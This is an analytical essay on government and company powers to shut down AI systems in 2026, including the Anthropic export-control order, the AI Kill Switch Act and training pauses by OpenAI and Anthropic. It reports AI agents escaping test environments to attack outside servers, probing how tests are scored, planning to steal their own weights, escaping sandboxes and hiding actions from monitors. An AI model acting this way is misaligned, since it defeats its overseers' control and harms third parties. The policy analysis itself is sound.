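RAND, an American research organisation, has examined how governments could prepare for a loss of control and what they could do if ordinary measures failed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response. They warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. They recommended that developers prepare fast and flexible containment measures, define how staff should escalate a problem, and rehearse. The July attack came a year later, and OpenAI's handling of the warning signs before it supports this advice.

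Responders also need to know whose system they are dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the source of the attack was a key need. If the agents run on a hosted model, officials who identify the model know which company to call, but with an open-weight model they still have to find out who is running it and where.

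*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers a rogue AI that has already spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Its preliminary analysis covers three options that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: damaging electronics with an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI tools against the rogue AI.

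All three options have highly uncertain effects and could themselves do catastrophic damage, according to a summary in iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*. A pulse might provoke nuclear retaliation, and the AI tools could get out of control. The internet has no central point from which anyone could turn it off, and a complete shutdown would devastate the economy and cut off people still trying to stop individual copies remotely.

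## Who may order a shutdown

RAND examined what governments could do about an AI system that nobody controls any more. If a company still controls its model and obeys the law, a government may be able to get the model shut down just by sending a letter. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Late that evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone.

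### The order of 12 June

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the directive reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on a Friday. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, but officials told the company that they had learned of a *jailbreak*, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. The public could use Fable 5, which had safeguards against dangerous hacking, while a smaller group could use Mythos 5, which had some of those safeguards lifted. A jailbreak of Fable 5 might therefore give anyone abilities that Anthropic had meant to reserve for that group.

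The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Under these rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology can count as a "deemed export" even if that person is in the United States. The order therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known use of American export controls to regulate a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

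In principle, Americans could have kept using both models, but Anthropic argued that the scope of the order forced it to disable them for all users. Otherwise, the company would have had to sort a very large number of customers by nationality. Many businesses had also built the models into their own software, which could pass on requests from foreign staff without Anthropic knowing who had made them. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

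Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. It said the jailbreak had unlocked the hacking abilities in only one specific instance. It also said the same technique could unlock similar abilities in other public models that the government had not acted against, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by frontier developers. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

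The order, which concerned one jailbreak, lasted 18 days. The department first let a small group of American cyber-security firms use Mythos 5, then lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. This gave the government continuing influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

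The episode shows that a government can get a widely used hosted model taken offline within hours. Anthropic took at most about seven hours after receiving the letter, while OpenAI took days in July to shut down most of one model family. The tasks were different, though, because turning customers away is much easier than finding every copy of a model running on a company's own computers.

Nobody claimed that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 had done anything on its own initiative, so the order did not test whether people could detect a system's misbehaviour or whether a system would resist being shut down. Anthropic also controlled the servers, which it would not have done with an open-weight model. Export controls are an odd tool for stopping a dangerous system because they govern who may use a technology. An agent operated only by American employees inside Anthropic could presumably have kept running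 without breaching the order.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, a bill that would create a dedicated shutdown power. Lieu's office complained in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in June. The bill would instead let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and officials would get no access to its servers.

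U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the draft dated 13 July, covers AI systems developed with computing power that cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company is covered if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

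The revenue test could leave out new models. A model released in June 2026 earned nothing in 2025, so if "such technology" means that particular model, the Act would not cover its developer for that model until 2027 at the earliest. On this reading, the Act would not have applied to Fable 5 in June. If the phrase means all of a company's expensive models together, the Act would cover a large developer throughout. The draft does not specify which meaning applies, though the Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days of the Act becoming law and every year after.

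A developer that publishes weights but offers no hosted service would also seem to fall outside the definition. The Secretary would have to consider how developers release their weights when updating the definition. But a wider definition would do little about copies that people have already downloaded.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures for less severe risks, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving to an earlier version helps only if that version does not have the same fault.

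The draft requires companies to maintain these abilities but does not require rehearsals. After ordering a shutdown, officials would have to verify it through an audit, an inspection or the company's operational data. They could also investigate a company at other times. Even so, a company might not fully test its switch until an emergency, when it would be most dangerous to discover that one version of a model was missing from the list.

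An emergency order would need a "covered incident", meaning that at least one of the following has happened outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
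- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions without authorisation, or gaining access to its own weights.

Only one of these involves any damage, so the government could order a shutdown before any damage occurred. The last item, which the draft calls a "loss-of-control scenario", is broader than that term usually implies because it applies even if the operators could stop the system at once. The order must also be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, which keeps an official from shutting down a major service over a minor fault.

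The Secretary would act through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and tell users where possible. Preserving the weights helps investigators and makes a mistaken shutdown easier to reverse.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. A company that used its full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before its request was decided, and the Secretary would be reviewing his or her own decision. The company could also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court's ruling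 and no expiry date for the order, and it does not require the Secretary to lift the order once the danger has passed.

Companies would face fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking the Act's rules and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, for defying an emergency order. For a company that earned $500 million a year from a model, the maximum fine for defying an order would be about 15 times the model's daily revenue. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a model could, in principle, pay that fine and still take in more than if it switched the model off. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to order compliance. But a court case and the hearing required before any fine both take time, and a fast-moving fault might not leave enough.

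### Whether it would have covered the Hugging Face attack

Lieu's office says the Act addresses the problems behind the June order and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is not clear that the emergency power would have applied to either.

The June order responded to a possible jailbreak. A user who bypasses a model's safeguards is misusing it, which is different from the model hiding its actions or pursuing a goal of its own. A jailbreak would therefore be hard to classify as a covered incident unless the misuse had already caused enormous damage. The Act would require companies to be able to suspend accounts that risk breaking the law or the terms of service, which might help with individual users who exploit a jailbreak. It would not clearly allow the government to withdraw the whole model because a jailbreak existed. The draft does not remove the Commerce Department's export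 controls.

The attack on Hugging Face looks more like the situation the Act's sponsors had in mind, but it began in a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming is a search for weaknesses by simulated attack. OpenAI could argue that all its agents' actions were part of a structured test that went wrong, and the department could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of the test.

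The department would probably win this argument. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. Under the draft, it also matters where the conduct occurs, not where it begins. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company with good lawyers could argue that the exemption still applies. The draft could remove this doubt by stating that the exemption ends when a system affects anyone outside the test.

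It is also unclear whether the Act would apply to this attack, because it covers a company only if the company makes the technology available to third parties. Broadband Breakfast cites a report that the agent used a model OpenAI had not released. Lieu's office attributes the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 to selected partners by the end of June. The Act more clearly applies if the second account is right. A gap for unreleased models is unfortunate because a developer's newest and most capable model usually runs inside the company before anyone else can use it.

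Whether the agents' goal was unintended could also be disputed. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that by most accounts the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". If he is right, the agents pursued their assigned goal by forbidden means, and the words "a goal that is not a goal intended" would not obviously apply. METR's finding that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored its answers supports the other side, because OpenAI had not asked them to find that out. Many of this year's incidents have involved agents overstepping their limits to finish a task, so a definition based on unauthorised conduct would cover them more reliably than one based on unintended goals.

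Even if every definition had applied, the Act would not have stopped the attack. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so its report would have been due on 4 August. An order before then might still have been useful, because officials checking the company's confirmation of a shutdown might have found the version of the model that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July.

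An earlier report would have had a better chance of preventing the attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal service. A requirement to report this within 15 days would have set a deadline of 20 July. A 48-hour requirement would have set it at 7 July, the day before the agents reached the public internet. Officials would have had very little time to read the report, see why it mattered and act. But the report could have brought in somebody who had no stake in resuming the tests.

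### Kennedy, California and the European Commission

Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, wants companies, not the government, to decide when to use an AI off switch. His AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to them but require a switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. On 16 September 2026, he sought unanimous consent to move the bill forward quickly, a procedure that a single senator can block. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study could delay action.

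Paul's worry that the requirement is too broad is reasonable if "advanced" isn't clearly defined. A cost threshold like the one in H.R. 9917 would address much of that worry, since few companies spend $100 million on computing for one system. Kennedy's approach helps only when a company wants to stop its model and can't, so it does nothing about a company that chooses not to.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a covered model, according to LegiPlex's summary. Requiring an off switch before training is stricter than requiring one at release, and it would have suited the incidents of 2026, many of which happened during tests. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the "best approach to protecting the public", according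 to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*.

In 2025, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, SB 53 does not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, as SB 1047 would have. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) explains that companies need to report only incidents involving deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, so a hacking incident like the one in July might not have to be reported.

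Newsom changed course in September 2026, after that attack and several others. He asked state agencies to recommend, among other things, how California could require a kill switch. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposes that developers show that they can shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. The report also proposes cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

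California officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people will lose control, to order a shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They could therefore act on a credible warning before a system had done anything wrong. Under H.R. 9917, the federal government could act only after an incident had occurred, but the incident could be small and threaten no catastrophe. California officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and cancel the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it.

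Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a *general-purpose model*, one that can perform many kinds of task. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and it can accept binding commitments to reduce the risk instead. Under Article 101, providers that fail to comply can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest companies, 3% of turnover could be far more than a few days of fines under H.R. 9917. But because the procedure leaves room for dialogue, it suits a risk that persists for months better than an attack that is over in three days.

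| | AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | AI Emergency Button Act | California's proposal | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting other officials | The company | State officials, if the company refuses to act | The European Commission |
| Trigger | A covered incident has occurred | The company's own judgement | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control | The Commission considers the measure necessary and appropriate |
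| Scope | Costly commercial models whose operators meet the revenue test | Advanced models sold in the United States | Advanced models from major developers | General-purpose models on the EU market |
| Review | Reconsideration by the Secretary, which does not suspend the order, then a federal appeals court | No government order to review | The courts, which could suspend the order | The EU courts |
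| Legal status in December 2026 | Bill, in a House committee at the last report | Bill, blocked from fast passage in the Senate | Recommendation without legal force | Law |

Each authority has limited geographical reach. The Commission can remove a model from the European market, but the model can keep running elsewhere. The American government has more control over American companies, and in June its order cut off users around the world. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called this ability a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. If more countries build their own models, each government will be able to stop a smaller share of the world's AI systems.

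### Prospects for the bills

By the start of December 2026, no American law had created a dedicated power to shut down an AI system. H.R. 9917 was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January. If it doesn't, a member will have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

Eleven other AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. That same week, senators in both parties expected AI legislation to make no progress, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. One of them, the Democrat Mark Warner, said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

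The elections in November improved the outlook for H.R. 9917. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-highest position in the House from January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Moran, Lieu's Republican co-sponsor, will help lead a new cross-party group on AI safety with more than two dozen members. Kennedy will be in the minority in the Senate, so he will probably find it harder to bring his own bill to a vote.

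California might act first, and its legislators could propose new bills from 7 December. But Congress could override a state law, and the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate federal bill on advanced AI, would have barred states from imposing certain new duties on developers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. How much of California's proposal could survive depends on which version passes, if any does.

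### Who should hold the switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would operate the kill switches that lawmakers want, what they would shut off, and when using them would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly specifies who, but what could be shut off and when depend heavily on how officials interpret proportionality and unintended goals.

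Companies know their systems best, see the warning signs first and can act without waiting for a legal process. But they lose revenue when they stop a model, while much of the harm from leaving it running may fall on other people. Officials have different incentives. The public will blame them if they ignore a warning and a disaster follows, but they don't bear the losses if they order a shutdown and the warning turns out to be false.

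A simple calculation shows how much a company and an official could disagree about when to stop a model. Suppose that stopping the model would cost $100 million, split equally between the company and its customers. If the model is dangerous and nobody stops it, it will do $1 billion of harm, of which the company would pay $100 million. Suppose also that the official feels responsible for all of the harm but for only $10 million of the cost. Stopping is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds the cost of stopping divided by the harm.

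| Point of view | Cost of stopping | Harm from not stopping | Stop if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | $100 million | $1 billion | 10% |
| The company | $50 million | $100 million | 50% |
| The official | $10 million | $1 billion | 1% |

With these invented figures, the company waits too long and the official acts too soon. Making companies pay for more of the harm would lower their threshold. If the company in the example had to pay for all of it, it would stop at 5% rather than 10%, because it would still ignore its customers' losses. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI to hold it legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. Liability is less useful against a catastrophe so large that no company could pay for it.

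Real companies sometimes stop in time, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, at some commercial cost. But nobody outside the company could overrule its staff when they let the June test continue or resumed testing in July. A government power to order a shutdown would have changed this only if the government had known about the problem.

Officials may also use the power for reasons unrelated to danger. Kahn reports that some observers saw the June order as another attempt by the Trump administration to punish Anthropic. In February, the president had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme concern about national security. Others thought Anthropic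 had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous its models were.

None of this proves that the order was a pretext. The department later lifted it in exchange for security commitments, which is consistent with a real security concern. But outsiders had little basis for judging the government's motive, because the letter gave no details and the government took no action against other models that Anthropic believed had the same weakness.

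H.R. 9917 would only partly solve this problem. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and on the determination behind the order, and a court could review the decision. But the draft sets no deadline for the report and does not require the order to describe the government's evidence. A company that wants to challenge an order within 48 hours needs to know that evidence immediately. The government could share it in confidence if publishing it would help attackers.

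Thierer thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the power or cause unforeseen problems with it than to stop an attack in time. He also expects companies to treat the legal requirements as enough and stop competing on safety, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety". His doubt that officials would act in time is strong where the government learns of an incident from a report that may arrive 15 days later. His objection about the baseline is weaker because many companies have not reached even that level. Requiring a working off switch would raise the minimum without preventing any developer from doing more.

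Supporters of the Act reply that the present situation is worse. Brendan Steinhauser of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut their systems down. Lieu's office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a shutdown capability. Legislators can learn little from the poll about how to design the power, since most people would agree that a dangerous machine should have an off switch. Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network argues that companies able to stop their agents will win customers and "ship faster", just as brakes let people drive fast. If he is right, an off switch will make operators more willing to grant agents autonomy, and an unreliable switch could then leave them worse off than having none.

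The June order is the supporters' best reply to the fear of misuse. The government could already take a model offline through export controls, and did so without a public explanation or a process designed for AI. That power would remain if H.R. 9917 were rejected, but it would also remain if the bill passed, and a government that found the Act's procedures inconvenient could go back to it. Legislators who want to prevent misuse would need to restrict the older power or attach similar safeguards to it.

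California's proposal comes closer to combining the strengths of both sides. The company acts first because it knows the system, and the state steps in if the company refuses. Officials must use the mildest sufficient measure, cancel the order when the danger passes and answer to a court, which limits what a hostile or overcautious official could do. The proposal's weakness is the time it takes to establish that a company has refused. A company can say that it is still investigating, as OpenAI did for weeks after finding the Medicare break-in. A fixed deadline for containing the system would prevent this, because officials could treat silence or further investigation after the deadline as a refusal.

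None of these arrangements lets a government shut down an AI system directly. The German broadcaster DW notes that even if H.R. 9917 passes, it will rely on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. A court can usually compel an American company with offices, bank accounts and identifiable executives to cooperate. It has much less influence over an anonymous group running downloaded weights on rented computers abroad. Even willing operators may be unable to carry out a shutdown order if the system has locked them out.

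## Whether people would bear the cost of stopping

An operator with the authority and the means to stop a system still has to accept the disruption. If it considers only its own interests, it will stop the system when

*probability of the loss × the part of the loss it would bear > cost of the interruption*

Suppose an alarm implies a 5% chance that a system will cause a loss of $200 million, of which $40 million would fall on the operator. Stopping the system would prevent the loss and cost the operator $5 million. Society would gain from stopping, because the expected loss is $10 million. But the operator's own expected loss is only $2 million, so it leaves the system running.

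Now suppose the operator has a tested fallback, such as an older program or a team of people ready to take over the work, which cuts the cost of stopping to $1 million. This is less than the operator's expected loss of $2 million, so it stops, even though neither the system's danger nor the operator's selfishness has changed.

The operator still has too little reason to prepare a fallback. Having one saves it $1 million per alarm, because it bears a cost of $1 million instead of an expected loss of $2 million. Society saves $9 million, because the same $1 million cost replaces an expected loss of $10 million. An operator that expected one such alarm would therefore refuse to spend $3 million on a fallback that would save society $9 million. This is an argument for making fallbacks compulsory, which H.R. 9917 would only require officials to consider.

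Partial measures can also change the operator's choice. The table adds throttling, which is assumed to cost $0.5 million and prevent 60% of the expected loss.

| Response to the alarm | Cost | Net gain for society | Net gain for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the system running | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Throttle it | $0.5 million | $5.5 million | $0.7 million |
| Stop it without a fallback | $5 million | $5 million | −$3 million |
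| Stop it with a tested fallback | $1 million | $9 million | $1 million |

An operator without a fallback would throttle the system, which in this example is slightly better for society than stopping it completely. Throttling would help much less if the system could do its damage in a single step.

Even a sensible policy of stopping will look wasteful most of the time. If each alarm implies a 5% chance of a loss, about 19 stops in 20 will turn out to be unnecessary. Without a fallback, 20 stops would cost $100 million and prevent, on average, one loss of $200 million. Society would save $100 million on average, but the manager who ordered the first ten stops may have spent $50 million without preventing any loss.

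Even without a fallback, the operator would stop if it were liable for more than half of the $200 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Under that standard, a company that had been careful might pay little, and so have little financial reason to stop. But ignoring an alarm might count as a failure to take reasonable care, which would give the company more financial reason to stop.

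### How dependence raises the cost

An office that has just started using an AI system can usually go back to its old way of working. After a few years, it may have cancelled the old software, lost the staff who knew how to use it, and connected other systems to the new one. Suppose this raises the cost of stopping from $1 million to $5 million and then to $20 million, while the alarm and society's expected loss of $10 million stay the same. At $1 million, the operator would stop the system. At $5 million, stopping would benefit society but not the operator. At $20 million, stopping would cost more than society's expected loss, so leaving the system running becomes the right choice for everyone, although the system is no safer.

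Dependence on an AI system limits an operator's control over it even when the off switch works. Each new connection to the system may have saved money, so no single decision need have been reckless. The operator might not notice until the first serious alarm that it had been giving up the ability to stop the system.

Some businesses are more exposed than others. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same frontier models, whereas large ones can afford to invest in a wider range. He advises organisations to list the models built into their critical processes and the providers, data and systems those processes rely on. A fallback that works for one business could fail if thousands needed it at once. For example, if all of a developer's customers switched to its main rival together, the rival might not have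 enough computers to serve them.

The outage of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of what the sudden loss of widely used software can do. The cyber-security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed procedures. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of those running Windows. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at about $5.4 billion.

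CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the disruption lasted for days because staff had to repair many machines by hand. The length of a stop can therefore be a poor guide to its cost. If stopping an AI system cost $5.4 billion, a 5% chance of disaster would justify stopping it only if the disaster would cause more than $108 billion in harm.

Stopping a hosted model should be easier to reverse than the CrowdStrike outage, since the developer can restart its servers and nobody has to visit millions of machines. The developer could also announce the stop in advance. But CrowdStrike's customers got the same software back and carried on as before. An organisation that lost a model for months would have to find another way of doing the work, and the outage provides little evidence of how hard or expensive that would be.

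### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in the months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the company made the announcement.

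OpenAI said the pause was prompted by the attack and by early evidence that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical hacking abilities. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tightening its security, without giving a figure. Some of the costs will continue, including those of expanded monitoring, which the company estimated uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

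Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued other research and work on customer-facing products during the pause. OpenAI gave up training time on future models, which could cost it sales later, but it did not withdraw a product that customers were already paying for.

In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered the company's internal use of its frontier models as well as reinforcement learning. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reports that OpenAI promised not to resume until it was confident further safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

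OpenAI resumed both activities on 1 October, after what it counted as an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown weaknesses. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses before it resumed, so the pause improved its security.

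Outsiders could not check much of this at the time. OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that training had resumed 22 days earlier. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

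### Anthropic's delays and its changed pledge

Anthropic suspended some hacking evaluations and some higher-risk reinforcement learning after its models broke into outside computer systems during tests. In its IPO prospectus, it disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from data. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company warned investors such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

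Amodei gave more detail in an essay on 30 November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining from November to January, by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. He called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

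The delay was partial because smaller experiments continued, and Amodei admitted these would make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers off improving its models' abilities and onto work such as safety and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 other employees. The transfers are a sacrifice too, and may slow the company for longer than the delay itself.

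Switching off all of Anthropic's products would cost the company more than delaying its next model. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, puts its revenue at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. A six-week shutdown would therefore put about $7.7 billion of revenue at risk, while a delay would not affect sales of existing products, at least for a while.

Anthropic would also have to keep paying many of its bills during a stop. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, reports that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. That averages between $45 billion and $64 billion a year. Its agreements with SpaceXAI alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the computers are available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic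 AI risks to humanity*. During a training delay, Anthropic can use spare computers to serve customers, but if it stopped serving customers as well, it would be paying for computers that brought in no revenue. It could survive this for some time, since it held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, but its managers and shareholders might not accept it.

Critics doubt how much Anthropic has given up. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or can check when it starts, and that Anthropic released new models on 9 November, while the delay was supposedly under way. It still accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

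It is also hard to tell whether investors welcomed the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

A better example of a costly decision may be Anthropic's choice to hold back its model Mythos from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as techtrenches.dev quotes him. If he is right, Anthropic gave up something its competitors could use. But Amodei has an interest in presenting the company as willing to make sacrifices.

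Anthropic weakened its formal commitment to stop in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge had been part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

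The change is easy to understand, because a company with a small lead loses more by pausing. But a model does not become safer when a rival catches up, so the commitment is weakest when the pressure to cut corners is probably greatest. The later delay shows that a company can stop without having promised to. A pledge would still be useful, because regulators and competitors can plan around a promise more easily than around a decision the company can reverse at any time.

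### Whether companies will give up revenue

If Anyone Builds It argues that companies explain warning signs away. When they saw models planning to steal their own weights, they dismissed each case, saying the model was too incompetent to succeed or the test was too contrived. OpenAI's staff likewise explained away the June alert.

The later pauses count against the strongest version of the argument, that companies will not stop at all when stopping is expensive. The reasons for stopping also became less dramatic. OpenAI's August pause followed a serious attack on another company, its September pause followed an incident it had contained, and Anthropic's pretraining delay followed no particular incident. Developers may have become more cautious. They may also have been responding to pressure from politicians and the public, in which case their caution might fade as news coverage declines.

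None of the pauses contradicts the narrower claim that companies will not switch off a product that is making money. Anthropic switched one off in June, but under a government order. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has given up revenue for its mission many times. thezvi replies that the company sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances outsiders can't see sometimes force its decisions.

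Anthropic's other new rule gives a rough idea of how competition affects a company's willingness to wait. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Its chief executive, Amodei, thinks the law should require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes the difference to the need to satisfy investors and keep up with competitors. Competition may not be the only reason, since Anthropic calls its rule an experiment and may lengthen the wait.

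### Longer and less convenient stops

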